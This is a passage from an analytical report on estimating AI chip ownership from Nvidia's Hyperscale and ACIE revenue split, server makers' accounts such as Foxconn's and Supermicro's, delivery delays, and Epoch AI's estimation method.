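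Nvidia has not named the company. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management believes it is SpaceX, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SPCX Now Accounts for 5% of Nvidia Revenue* (2026). SpaceX owns xAI and has begun selling computing capacity to others. Leong (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* that cloud hosting agreements were driving growth at SpaceX's AI division. Selling capacity would count as a change of business model, and a company filling a few very large sites might well buy in bursts.

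SpaceX is the best guess, because the other obvious candidates fit less well. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on the day of the reclassification, Kress placed neoclouds, including CoreWeave, in ACIE. Oracle was already a public cloud, and it was building data centres so quickly in 2025 that it is unlikely to have almost stopped buying for a quarter.

Munster estimated that SpaceX's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from about 3% in the April 2026 quarter to about 5% in the July quarter. But if SpaceX is the company that moved, Nvidia's figures put its April share at just over 6%, so its share fell.

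His July estimate of about $4.8 billion still helps separate the reclassification from a real change in demand. S&P Global (2026) reported that Hyperscale revenue for the July quarter beat analysts' forecasts by 11.7%, while ACIE revenue missed by 4.1%. Analysts had made those forecasts before Nvidia moved the company from ACIE to Hyperscale. Putting $4.8 billion back into ACIE would leave Hyperscale almost exactly on forecast and ACIE about 7% above it, and would lower Hyperscale's share of data-centre revenue from 55% to about 49%.

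### Do the two lines include purchases through server makers?

Nvidia's definitions of Hyperscale and ACIE don't mention intermediaries, but together the two categories account for all data-centre revenue, including everything Nvidia sells to server makers. This suggests that both include indirect sales. Foxconn, for example, is neither a public cloud nor a consumer internet company, and if Nvidia treated it as an "industrial" customer, racks built for Microsoft would count under ACIE instead of Hyperscale. The split only makes sense if Nvidia assigns such sales to the expected end customer.

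xAI has been a large customer of branded server makers, so a count of Nvidia's direct sales would have missed much of its equipment. If SpaceX is the company that moved and accounts for the $29.5 billion, Nvidia must have counted at least some of SpaceX's indirect purchases.

Nvidia must count every data-centre sale as either Hyperscale or ACIE, even when it doesn't know the end customer. It has not explained how it classifies those sales. If it puts them in ACIE by default, the Hyperscale figure will be somewhat too low whenever hyperscalers buy equipment that Nvidia can't trace to them.

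### The April 2025 mismatch

Nvidia's statement about the April 2025 quarter conflicts with the breakdown it published in May 2026. On its earnings call for that quarter, Nvidia said large cloud service providers accounted for just under 50% of data-centre revenue, or about $19 billion. The later breakdown gives $17.6 billion, or 45%, for all of Hyperscale, which should be at least as large because it is supposed to include both the public clouds and consumer internet companies such as Meta. The July 2024 quarter has the same problem, with 45% for cloud providers on the call and 40% for Hyperscale in the May 2026 breakdown.

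Nvidia doesn't explain this in its notes to the series. A change in what counts as data-centre revenue is not the reason. Our World in Data (2026) found that in the eight quarters Nvidia reported under both systems, Edge Computing, the new name for everything else, equalled the sum of the old categories outside the data centre.

The August version raises April 2025 to 57%, which resolves the contradiction only if Nvidia's "large cloud service providers" had included the company it later moved. There is some support for this. In the August version, Hyperscale exceeds the share given on the call by about 6 percentage points in July 2024, 6 in January 2025, 8 in April 2025 and 9 in July 2025. A steady gap would be expected if Meta and other internet companies made up the difference. In the May version, the gap swings from about minus 5 points to plus 4, minus 4 and plus 8.

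There are reasons for doubt, however. The comparison covers only four quarters, and Nvidia rounded the shares it gave on the calls. If the company is SpaceX, Nvidia would have had to treat xAI as a large cloud provider before its business model changed. The statement for January 2026 also fits the older grouping better, since "slightly over 50%" is much closer to the May version's 54% than to the August version's 68%.

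Nvidia may have used "large cloud service providers" loosely. It never published a list of the companies in that group, which could have included CoreWeave or another big neocloud that Nvidia now places in ACIE. This is the simplest explanation because it doesn't require a mistake in Nvidia's figures.

Rented capacity could have had a similar effect. When a neocloud bought chips to serve a contract with Microsoft, Nvidia may have credited them to Microsoft in 2025 and to the neocloud in 2026. Nvidia may also have revised its estimates of indirect sales after learning where server makers had sent their racks. A difference of $2 billion or more would be a large revision for one quarter, but Nvidia's revenue from Taiwan-based customers alone was $23.6 billion in fiscal 2025, so indirect sales were large enough to allow it.

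Whatever the cause, analysts cannot safely join the 2025 statements to the new series as if both measured the same companies. Anyone who did so using the May version would see the cloud companies' share fall in April 2025 and recover three months later, but the change of definition might explain the entire apparent fall.

The focus of the SEC's accounting inquiry is not public, and AFP's November 2026 article in The New Indian Express does not link the inquiry to how Nvidia assigns revenue to end customers.

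### Who is inside Hyperscale?

Nvidia has not published a list of the companies it counts in Hyperscale. Oracle almost certainly belongs there, because it runs a public cloud and Epoch AI counts it among the top five companies that Kress mentioned for January 2026. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...*, names only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as hyperscalers, but as examples rather than a complete list.

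If all five companies are in Hyperscale, the company Nvidia moved there in August brings the total to at least six. On that month's call, Kress still spoke of the "top-five hyperscalers" when discussing capital expenditure. Using Hyperscale's share of revenue as the five companies' share would therefore overstate what the five bought.

Nvidia probably counts AI model makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic in ACIE when they buy their own chips. Kress listed AI labs separately from hyperscalers on the August call, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a public cloud in the usual sense. But if SpaceX is the company that moved, Hyperscale now includes the chips of one model maker, xAI. When a model maker rents chips from Microsoft or Oracle, those chips should also count as Hyperscale, because the cloud company bought them.

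Neoclouds are the clearest case, since Kress said outright that ACIE includes them. She also said that hyperscalers were helping to drive ACIE's growth by buying capacity to supplement what they had built. Chips that CoreWeave buys and rents to Microsoft should therefore count as ACIE, even if only Microsoft uses them. This classification works for counting who owns the hardware, but it makes Hyperscale a poor measure of how much computing power the hyperscalers can use.

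Ordinary companies buying their own AI servers account for only a minority of ACIE revenue, despite the "industrial and enterprise" in its name. Kress said that sales of equipment installed on customers' own premises over the previous twelve months came to $8 billion in the automotive industry and $7 billion in finance, manufacturing and health care combined. Even if all of this belongs to ACIE, it is only about 14% of the line's $108.7 billion for the same period. Neoclouds probably account for much of the rest, including sales to government-backed projects, which Nvidia says it makes mainly through regional neoclouds.

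Nvidia's definition of Hyperscale isn't limited by country, so in the older quarters it may include Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which run public clouds and large consumer internet businesses. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $25.0 billion of Nvidia's revenue across all products in fiscal 2025, so including the big Chinese platforms could noticeably raise the Hyperscale figure for that year. It would also worsen the April 2025 mismatch by leaving less of the 45% for American companies. This matters less for recent quarters, since Nvidia's licensed shipments of H200 chips to customers based in China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in July 2026.

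## What can the accounts of server makers and distributors add?

Nvidia uses private information to estimate where server makers send its chips, and outsiders can't check the estimate. Server makers, which are one step closer to the eventual owner, publish their own accounts. These accounts don't list who received which chips, but they help rule out some candidates for Nvidia's largest customers. They also give a rough idea of how much hardware Nvidia has sold that has not yet reached its owner.

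### Foxconn and other Taiwanese companies

Each quarter, Foxconn reports the share of its revenue that comes from cloud and networking equipment, which includes ordinary servers and network switches as well as AI servers. The share was 54% in the quarter to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Hon Hai Posts Record Quarterly Profit as Cloud and Networking Lead Sales* (2026). Morningstar put Foxconn's total revenue at NT$3.016 trillion, so cloud and networking sales were about NT$1.63 trillion ($50 billion), up from about NT$865 billion a year earlier.

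AI servers make up only part of Foxconn's cloud and networking sales. Foxconn said its cumulative AI-server revenue had reached NT$1 trillion by the end of September 2025, according to *Apple and Nvidia supplier Foxconn profit beats estimates on AI server boom*. Percentages reported by Focus Taiwan imply that it sold about NT$1.6 trillion of cloud and networking equipment in the six months before that date. Even if all of the NT$1 trillion came in those six months, AI servers would account for only about 62% of those sales.

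Nvidia's revenue from all Taiwan-based customers, $30.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026, sets another limit. If Foxconn had made all of those purchases and resold them immediately, Nvidia products would still account for only about 60% of Foxconn's cloud and networking revenue. The rest would be memory, other processors, cooling, servers with other companies' chips, and Foxconn's own costs and profit. The limit would be higher if Nvidia counts some Foxconn subsidiaries as customers outside Taiwan.

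Foxconn's revenue can also rise without it selling more servers. Its gross margin was 6.35% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *Foxconn reports record third-quarter profit as AI demand soars*, so the cost of its products was almost 94% of revenue. When memory becomes more expensive, Foxconn passes much of the increase on to clients. EconoTimes reported that higher component costs were squeezing its margin in 2026.

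A count of racks would avoid this problem. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026), Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, forecast "high double digit growth" in AI rack shipments. But calculating a number of chips from a growth rate requires knowing the starting number of racks.

Foxconn's accounts reveal even less about its customers. Taiwanese companies follow international accounting standards, which have the same 10% rule as the American ones and also let companies withhold names. Foxconn's revenue includes iPhone assembly, so the 10% threshold is high. Based on revenue in the September quarter, a cloud company would have to spend about $9 billion a quarter with Foxconn to reach it.

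Foxconn is also becoming an end customer. It planned to invest up to NT$42 billion, about $1.3 billion, in AI computing clusters and supercomputing centres between December 2025 and December 2026, according to Quartr's *Hon Hai Precision Industry (2317) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. An analyst who assigned all of Foxconn's chips to its clients would miss the chips it keeps for its own use, although the planned investment is tiny compared with its server sales.

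Analysts forecast that Quanta will earn NT$2.5 trillion (about $76 billion) in AI-server revenue in 2026, but that figure covers racks with several companies' chips. Wistron's revenue includes that of Wiwynn, a separately listed affiliate that builds servers for cloud companies, so adding the two would count Wiwynn's revenue twice. Adding Foxconn Industrial Internet's revenue to its parent's would cause the same double counting.

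The Taiwanese figures come out quickly because listed companies there publish their revenue every month. *Nvidia supplier Hon Hai’s sales beat on continued AI demand* (Wu, 2026) reported a 40% rise in Foxconn's quarterly sales five days after the quarter ended. Such figures give an early view of demand, but they don't show who is buying.

### Supermicro's largest customers

Supermicro discloses more about its AI business. The table combines figures from Supermicro's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), The Biggish's *Supermicro posts $12.7B quarter on AI infrastructure rush, one customer pays 63%*, AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings* and Ehsan's *This One Customer Is Now 44% of Super Micro's Revenue* (2026). Supermicro's fiscal year ends in June.

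| Period | Revenue | AI systems' share | Largest disclosed customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $12.7 billion | 84% | 63%, about $8.0 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.1 billion | About 60% | Not given |
| Year to June 2026 | $39.1 billion | Not given | 28%, about $10.9 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $19.9 billion | About 71% | 44%, about $8.8 billion |

Supermicro doesn't name the 63% customer or the 28% customer, but they are probably the same company. The 63% customer's purchases of $8.0 billion in one quarter were about 20% of the whole year's revenue, and Supermicro mentioned only one customer of that size for the year. If they are the same company, it spent only about $2.9 billion in the other three quarters combined.

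The 44% customer may be a different company. Ehsan's leading candidate is SpaceX, because Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in June that his company was helping to build another very large data centre for SpaceX and xAI. *Supermicro's record US$60 billion orders, tied to SpaceX, overshadow soft revenue* (Hsiao, 2026) also linked SpaceX to the orders Supermicro had taken that spring. Supermicro has not confirmed that SpaceX is the 44% customer or that the orders were tied to it, and Liang gave no dollar amounts.

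Supermicro's largest customer may be the company that Nvidia moved from ACIE to Hyperscale. The company Nvidia moved appears to have bought $8.4 billion from Nvidia in the quarter to January 2026, close to the $8.0 billion that Supermicro's customer spent between October and December. However, Supermicro's price includes much besides Nvidia products. The company Nvidia moved also bought about $10 billion in the quarters on either side, far more than Supermicro's customer spent outside its one big quarter. If they are the same company, it must have bought much of its equipment elsewhere. This is possible because, as Ehsan notes, Supermicro shares the SpaceX work with Dell, but the similar amounts could also be a coincidence.

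Supermicro also said that nine customers each brought in more than $1 billion in the year to June 2026, up from four the year before. This gives a rough idea of how many large buyers one server maker can have.

Some of Supermicro's customers are intermediaries too. Sales to enterprises and through resellers (the "channel") made up about a quarter of revenue in the September quarter. The category that includes large data centres also covers machines that other companies sell under their own brands. Medici List noted in a summary of Supermicro's annual report that the company reached thousands of end users indirectly.

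### Was Supermicro one of Nvidia's largest buyers?

Supermicro's accounts rule it out as the customer that provided 22% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. It had remained a candidate because it is an American company. Supermicro (2026) reported a cost of sales of $34.8 billion for the year to June 2026, and its inventories grew by $8.2 billion, so it spent about $43 billion on goods and production, including parts from every supplier. The 22% customer spent about $47.5 billion with Nvidia alone in the year to January 2026, when Supermicro was smaller.

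These accounts were preliminary and unaudited, and Supermicro's board was reviewing some transactions because of export-control concerns. Only a very large correction could change the result.

Supermicro also probably wasn't either of the two American companies that each bought more than $12.6 billion from Nvidia in its April 2026 quarter. Supermicro's total revenue was $10.2 billion between January and March and $11.1 billion between April and June. That leaves the hyperscalers, Dell and the American distributors as the main candidates.

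This may change when Nvidia publishes its delayed report for the October quarter. Ten percent of its revenue for that quarter is $11.6 billion. secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026) lists a gross margin of 12.7%, which implies that Supermicro spent about $17.4 billion on the products it sold in the September quarter. If two-thirds of that went to Nvidia, Supermicro would be at the 10% threshold.

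Dell reports orders, shipments and backlog for AI servers separately from its other business, but those totals don't show who bought the servers or how much Dell paid Nvidia. A distributor's totals are even harder to use because they mix AI servers with laptops, software and other products.

### Full price or only a fee

Before comparing server makers, an analyst needs to know whether their revenue includes the price of the chips. American and international accounting standards decide this with much the same test. A company that controls a product before passing it to the customer is a "principal" and records the full price as revenue. An "agent", which only arranges or helps with another company's sale, records its fee.

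Consigned chips clearly stay out of a server maker's revenue, but it is harder to decide whether to count chips that the server maker buys on a client's instructions. Accountants then consider who is responsible for supplying the product, who loses money if it goes unsold and who sets the price.

Suppose a hyperscaler agrees on a chip price with Nvidia and tells an ODM to buy at that price and charge the same amount. The ODM has little say over the price, and may not risk being left with the chips if the hyperscaler must take them. It could conclude that it never controlled the chips and leave their cost out of its revenue, even though Nvidia invoiced it for them. Nvidia would then report a large sale to the ODM, while the ODM would report only a small fee.

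Supermicro's margins suggest that it usually records the full price of the chips in its servers as revenue. Its gross margin was 9.9% in the March 2026 quarter, when AI systems brought in more than 80% of revenue. In the next quarter, AI's share fell to about 60% and the margin rose to 17.5%. Supermicro attributed about three-quarters of the improvement to its mix of customers and products. Reselling expensive chips at a small markup would lower the margin most when AI systems make up more of its sales.

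Distributors make the same distinction. TD Synnex publishes "gross billings", the total amount it invoices, alongside its lower revenue figure, because it records some sales on a net basis.

### Why the figures don't add up

Mixing the two methods distorts estimates of both the size of the market and the server makers' shares of it. In this invented example, a chipmaker sells 100 chips for $40,000 each. Server maker A buys 60 of them and resells them in finished servers. A cloud company buys the other 40 directly and pays server maker B to assemble its servers. Both server makers charge $10,000 per chip for other parts and labour.

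| Company | Chips handled | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | 100 | $4.0 million |
| Server maker A, which resells chips | 60 | $3.0 million |
| Server maker B, which only assembles | 40 | $0.4 million |
| Total revenue | | $7.4 million |
| What end customers actually paid | | $5.0 million |

The extra $2.4 million is the price of A's 60 chips, which is counted in both the chipmaker's revenue and A's revenue. To correct the total, an analyst would need to subtract what A paid for chips, but real server makers rarely publish that figure. Counting only the server makers' revenue avoids the duplication but leaves out the $1.6 million of chips that the cloud company bought for itself. It also makes A look far too big, because A has 88% of server makers' revenue but only 60% of the chips.

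Even when a server maker records the full price of its servers, its AI revenue doesn't reliably show how many chips it sold. Supermicro's AI systems brought in about $14.2 billion in the September quarter. If accelerators made up 60% of the price, they would account for $8.5 billion of that revenue, and at 80% they would account for $11.3 billion. Some of those chips would be AMD's, because Supermicro also builds servers with AMD accelerators.

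The companies' reporting periods also differ. Foxconn's and Supermicro's latest quarter ended on 30 September, Nvidia's on 25 October and Dell's at the end of October. With sales growing by 20% a quarter, a 25-day difference alone changes a quarterly total by about 5%.

### Hardware waiting in stock

Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, or about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, according to Epoch AI. These goods were unsold, so they were not in Nvidia's revenue, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its ownership figures.

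Chips in a server maker's stock, by contrast, are already counted in Nvidia's revenue and in ownership estimates based on it. Supermicro had $12.9 billion of inventory at the end of June 2026, up from $4.7 billion a year earlier, and said it was building up stock for higher sales. Even if all of this inventory had been Nvidia hardware, it would have equalled only about two weeks of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the July quarter. Other server makers also hold stock, so the total is larger.

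Supermicro calculated that its June inventory equaled 119 days of sales, measured at cost. Hess (2026), in *Supermicro eyes faster cash conversion as turnaround times shrink to 74 days*, reported faster turnaround in the following quarter, and AlphaSense's summary gives a target of 50 days. Supermicro's stock may still have grown. If the 74 days are also days of inventory, the company held about $14 billion on average during the September quarter, more than in June.

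Some of the delay comes from the server maker's customers. Supermicro said customers' problems with power, cooling and networking had held back its sales in the June quarter. About $2.3 billion of its September-quarter revenue came from deployments it had expected to complete earlier.

### How much does the delay inflate the total?

Suppose Nvidia's sales grow by 20% every quarter and each chip takes exactly one quarter to reach its owner. If Nvidia sells 120 chips this quarter, it sold 100 in the last one, about 83 in the one before, and so on. Adding up the whole series gives 720 chips sold. The latest 120 are still on their way, so owners have received 600, or about 83%. For other growth rates and delays, the formula is:

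Delivered share of all chips sold = 1 ÷ (1 + quarterly growth rate)^(delay in quarters)

At the same growth rate, owners would have about 86% of the chips sold if the delay were 74 days, and about 79% if it were 119 days.

Growth of 20% a quarter is close to what Nvidia has achieved. Its data-centre revenue from February 2024 to October 2026 was $580.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came in the final quarter. If everything sold in that quarter was still in transit, owners had received 81% of the total by value. Including sales from before 2024 would raise this share slightly.

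The missing share is larger when researchers count computing power rather than dollars, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as many H100-equivalents in 2025 as in 2024, while its data-centre revenue grew by 68% in roughly the same period. Tripling in a year means growing by about 32% a quarter, so a one-quarter delay would leave owners with 76% of the computing power sold.

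For a count of owners, however, the delay applies only to chips that an intermediary buys and resells. If end customers bought half of Nvidia's chips directly and intermediaries took one quarter to resell the rest, the overstatement at 20% growth would be about 8% of all chips sold, rather than 17%.

### When a delay changes ownership shares

An equal delay for everyone makes the total too large but hardly affects each group's share, provided the groups are growing at similar rates. Nvidia's August version of the Hyperscale and ACIE figures, extended to October 2026, can show this. The table gives Hyperscale's share of data-centre revenue since February 2024, leaving out the latest quarter for whichever group has a delay:

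| Assumed delay | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| One quarter for both groups | 58.2% |
| One quarter for ACIE only | 62.9% |
| One quarter for Hyperscale only | 52.9% |

Applying the same delay to both Hyperscale and ACIE changes the share by less than half a percentage point, because the latest quarter added similar proportions to their cumulative purchases (22% and 24%, respectively). Delaying only one group changes the share by about five percentage points, but this is an extreme case because companies in both groups buy some of their chips through server makers.

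ACIE chips probably take longer on average to reach their owners than hyperscalers' chips do, because neoclouds and ordinary companies rely heavily on branded server makers. If so, a count based on Nvidia's sales slightly understates the hyperscalers' share of the chips that owners have received. The opposite could be true if hyperscalers also buy mostly through ODMs and their custom racks take longer to build than standard servers.

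For a single company that buys in bursts, the error can be much larger. Supermicro's largest customer in the year to June 2026 appears to have received $8.0 billion of equipment in one quarter and about $2.9 billion in the other three. If Supermicro bought the chips for that $8.0 billion of equipment a quarter before delivering it, an estimate based on Nvidia's sales would have assigned them to the customer about three months too soon.

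## How do researchers turn sales into estimates of who owns the chips?

Researchers usually estimate ownership by taking the chipmaker's total sales and dividing them among the buyers. Epoch AI has published its method, which makes it a good case to work through. It launched the results in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and they underlie its estimate that five hyperscalers owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. For each hyperscaler, the method described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes down to this:

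Company's Nvidia chips = Nvidia's sales of chips not made for China × company's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue × correction for discounts

The company's share is the hardest part to find because Nvidia doesn't publish it. Epoch AI takes it from estimates that Bloomberg analysts and the research firm Omdia made in 2024 and early 2025, and adjusts them for later years.

### From revenue to a number of chips

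Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's data-centre revenue and subtracts revenue from networking equipment. Nvidia calls the remainder "Compute". It has made up 80–85% of data-centre revenue in recent years, according to the separate *Methodology* for Epoch AI's chip sales estimates. In fiscal 2026 it was 84%. Compute includes some software and cloud services, but these brought in only about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024.

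Dividing this revenue by the average price of a chip gives the number sold. Nvidia doesn't publish its prices either, so Epoch AI relies on media reports and analysts. In an earlier version of the calculation, Epoch AI assumed that an H100 cost between $20,000 and $40,000. At those prices, $10 billion of revenue would mean between 250,000 and 500,000 chips.

If the assumed price is wrong, every buyer's count is wrong in the same proportion. Microsoft might have far more or far fewer chips than estimated, but its estimated share of Nvidia's chips would stay the same. Errors in the estimates of each buyer's share of Nvidia's revenue would change how the chips are divided among buyers in the estimate.

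### The Bloomberg and Omdia estimates

Bloomberg's analysts estimated that, up to January 2025, 19% of Nvidia's total revenue came from Microsoft, 9.3% from Meta, 7.5% from Amazon and 5.6% from Alphabet, Google's parent. Five months earlier, they had put Alphabet ahead of Amazon, 7% to 6%.

Omdia counted chips instead of dollars. It estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 (Confino, 2024, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*). Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs* gives Omdia's estimates for Meta (224,000), Amazon (196,000) and Google (169,000). Omdia also attributed 125,000 to Oracle.

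To combine the two sources, Epoch AI has to convert Omdia's chips into shares of revenue. It assumes that the five companies together provided 45% of Nvidia's total revenue. That is Bloomberg's 41.4% for four companies plus an allowance for Oracle. It then divides the 45% in proportion to Omdia's counts. For Microsoft, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Omdia's counts for the five companies add up to 1,199,000 chips, of which Microsoft's 485,000 are 40.5%.
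2. Multiplying 40.5% by 45% gives Microsoft 18.2% of Nvidia's total revenue.
3. The average of 18.2% and Bloomberg's 19% is 18.6%.
4. Dividing 18.6% by 0.88 gives 21.1% of data-centre revenue.

The last step is needed because Nvidia's total revenue includes gaming and other products that Epoch AI assumes hyperscalers don't buy. Data-centre products made up about 88% of revenue in fiscal 2025, so hyperscalers' purchases are a larger share of data-centre revenue than of total revenue.

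| Company | Bloomberg | Omdia, rescaled | Simple average | Epoch AI's figure | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18.2% | 18.6% | 19% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 9.5% | 11% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7% | 8% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 7% | 8% |
| Total of the four | 41.4% | 40.3% | 40.9% | 42.5% | 48% |

Epoch AI describes its figures as rounded averages, but those for Meta and Google are above the simple average of the two sources. Bloomberg's higher August 2024 estimates for both companies may explain part of the difference.

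The rescaling uses only the ratios between Omdia's counts. Epoch AI scaled those counts to fit Bloomberg's total for the hyperscalers, so they can't confirm that total. Using the counts directly would give Microsoft a lower share. Omdia's count of 485,000 for Microsoft is 18% of the roughly 2.7 million Hoppers that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2024. Nvidia's total would need to have been about 2.3 million for Microsoft's share to be 21%.

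### How does Omdia trace the chips?

Omdia bases its estimates on companies' disclosed capital spending, server shipments and supply chain information, according to a Financial Times report carried by the NZ Herald. Server shipments are the most direct evidence of where chips went after Nvidia sold them. Like Nvidia's own estimates, they are most useful for identifying the buyer when an ODM builds racks to one hyperscaler's design. The published description doesn't explain how Omdia links a shipment to a named buyer or resolves conflicts between the different kinds of evidence.

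Using capital spending also limits how far outsiders can check the result. If Omdia raised its estimate for Microsoft because Microsoft was spending heavily, a match between the estimate and that spending would be weak evidence that the estimate is right.

Omdia's paying clients may see more than the public does. Epoch AI warns that it relies heavily on the industry research that firms make public, and that its own work is no substitute for the research they don't publish. Several news outlets reported Omdia's numbers in December 2024, but they were all repeating the same estimate.

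One reason to doubt Omdia's counts is that Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than the 224,000 Omdia counted. The plan would have given Meta about 12.5% of the Hoppers that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold, compared with about 8% on Omdia's count. But Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan. It may have bought AMD chips instead of some of the Hoppers, since Omdia credits it with 173,000 AMD chips.

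Omdia's estimate of Nvidia's total chip sales in 2024 is also well below Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggests that Omdia may have covered only part of the year, which is plausible for an estimate published in mid-December. If some companies received unusually large deliveries in the last weeks of 2024, the ratios between companies would be slightly wrong too.

Chip counts can also mislead when the chips differ in computing power. TechRadar based its headline *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips* on Omdia's estimate that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips. But those orders included the H20, a less powerful Hopper chip that Nvidia made to comply with US export controls, so ByteDance could have more chips than Meta but much less computing power.

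Nvidia's statement that one indirect customer accounted for 19% of its revenue in fiscal 2024 gives some support to the general pattern. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Nvidia should disclose any customer above 10%, so the second-largest was at most about half as big, unless Nvidia measured its indirect sales wrongly. Bloomberg's figure of 9.3% for Meta fits this, but both that figure and Bloomberg's 19% for Microsoft may not be independent of Nvidia's statement.

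### Updating the shares for 2025

Epoch AI had no comparable analyst estimates for 2025, so it started from the 2024 shares and adjusted them. Keeping Microsoft at 21% assumes that its purchases grew from about $24 billion in fiscal 2025 to $41 billion in fiscal 2026, as fast as Nvidia's data-centre revenue. This assumption matters a lot because Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so most of the total comes from the year with weaker evidence.

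Epoch AI adjusted the shares for each quarter to add up to what Nvidia had told investors about its large cloud customers, or hyperscalers. It also kept the Nvidia spending of Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, in line with their capital expenditure, and then raised Oracle's figure somewhat.

Nvidia's statements for much of 2025 implied a combined share of about 50% for the four large cloud companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The analysts' 2024 estimates gave the first three only 37%, and Oracle probably had less than 8%, leaving the total at least five points short. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimated shares for Amazon, Google and Oracle. It also raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13% because the company's capital expenditure had grown quickly.

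Epoch AI's summary for the year gives Microsoft 21%, Meta about 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. These numbers don't exactly match the steps it describes. Epoch AI says it moved Amazon up a point and Google down a point to follow Bloomberg's latest estimate, and added about two points to each. Starting from 8% each, that would put Google at 9% but Amazon at 11%, two points above the summary's figure. Two points of fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue is $3.9 billion, which isn't trivial for one company.

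For the quarter to January 2026, when Nvidia's figure also covered Meta, Epoch AI reduced all five companies' shares so that they added up to 53%. This adjustment assumes that no company's share fell much more than another's.

Reported orders give a rough minimum for some companies' purchases. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, equal to about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the following year. Some of those orders were later delayed or cancelled because the racks overheated. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that Amazon's or Google's share in 2025 was 5% or less, or that it rose to around 15%. Those limits correspond to purchases of $9.7 billion and $29 billion in fiscal 2026.

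### Chips made for China

Nvidia designed the H20, A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. American hyperscalers have no reason to buy these chips, so Epoch AI assigns them to Chinese customers before dividing up the rest.

Epoch AI assumes that a hyperscaler's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue equals its share of revenue from flagship chips. Taken literally, this would slightly underestimate the hyperscaler's chips in periods when Nvidia sold a lot to China, because removing the China-specific chips shrinks the total that the share applies to. For example, if those chips bring in $10 of every $100 of data-centre revenue and a hyperscaler spends $20, it provides 20% of all revenue but 22% of the $90 spent on other products.

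Epoch AI also assumes that hyperscalers buy the same mix of chip models as other customers outside China. It counts a Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a company that received Blackwells earlier than others would have more computing power than its share of spending suggests.

### Correcting for discounts

Large customers usually pay less per chip. If Epoch AI divided a hyperscaler's spending by the average price across all customers, it would count too few chips. The correction follows from a simple model in which *p* is the full price, *d* is the hyperscalers' discount and *h* is the share of chips they buy:

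Average price = h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

A hyperscaler pays p(1 − d). Dividing the average price by this gives the number of chips it gets for its money, compared with a customer paying the average:

Correction = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers buy half of the chips, a 5% discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Microsoft's 21% of revenue would then correspond to 21.5% to 22.2% of the chips.

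In this formula, *h* is a share of chips, but Epoch AI uses the hyperscalers' share of revenue, which is also about half. If *h* is a share of revenue, the correction becomes 1 ÷ (1 − d(1 − h)), which gives 1.026 and 1.053. These values differ too little from the earlier ones to matter.

The size of the discount is less certain. Epoch AI takes its range of 5–10% from SemiAnalysis, which compared what hyperscalers and two groups of neoclouds paid for servers. A server's price includes the server maker's profit and many parts that Nvidia doesn't sell. If a hyperscaler saves money only because its ODM charges a smaller markup than Dell does, Nvidia receives the same amount for each chip, so the estimate needs no correction. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia supports neoclouds to avoid depending on a few powerful buyers, and this support may reduce the hyperscalers' price advantage.

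### Random draws and what they leave out

None of these inputs is known exactly, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks a random value for Nvidia's total chip sales and another for, say, Meta's share, and multiplies them. Epoch AI publishes the median result as its estimate, along with a range containing the middle 90% of the results.

The ranges for two companies can overlap even when it is clear which one has more chips. Suppose Nvidia sold between 10 million and 14 million chips, and company A had 20–22% of them while company B had 17–19%. A would have between 2.0 million and 3.1 million chips, and B between 1.7 million and 2.7 million. These ranges overlap, but A has more chips however many Nvidia sold, because both shares are of the same total and A's is larger.

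The simulation covers only the uncertainties that Epoch AI builds into it. For example, it doesn't add an allowance for chips still with server makers. If Nvidia consistently credited hyperscalers with racks that went elsewhere, drawing more random numbers would not reveal the error.

### The remainder, called "Other"

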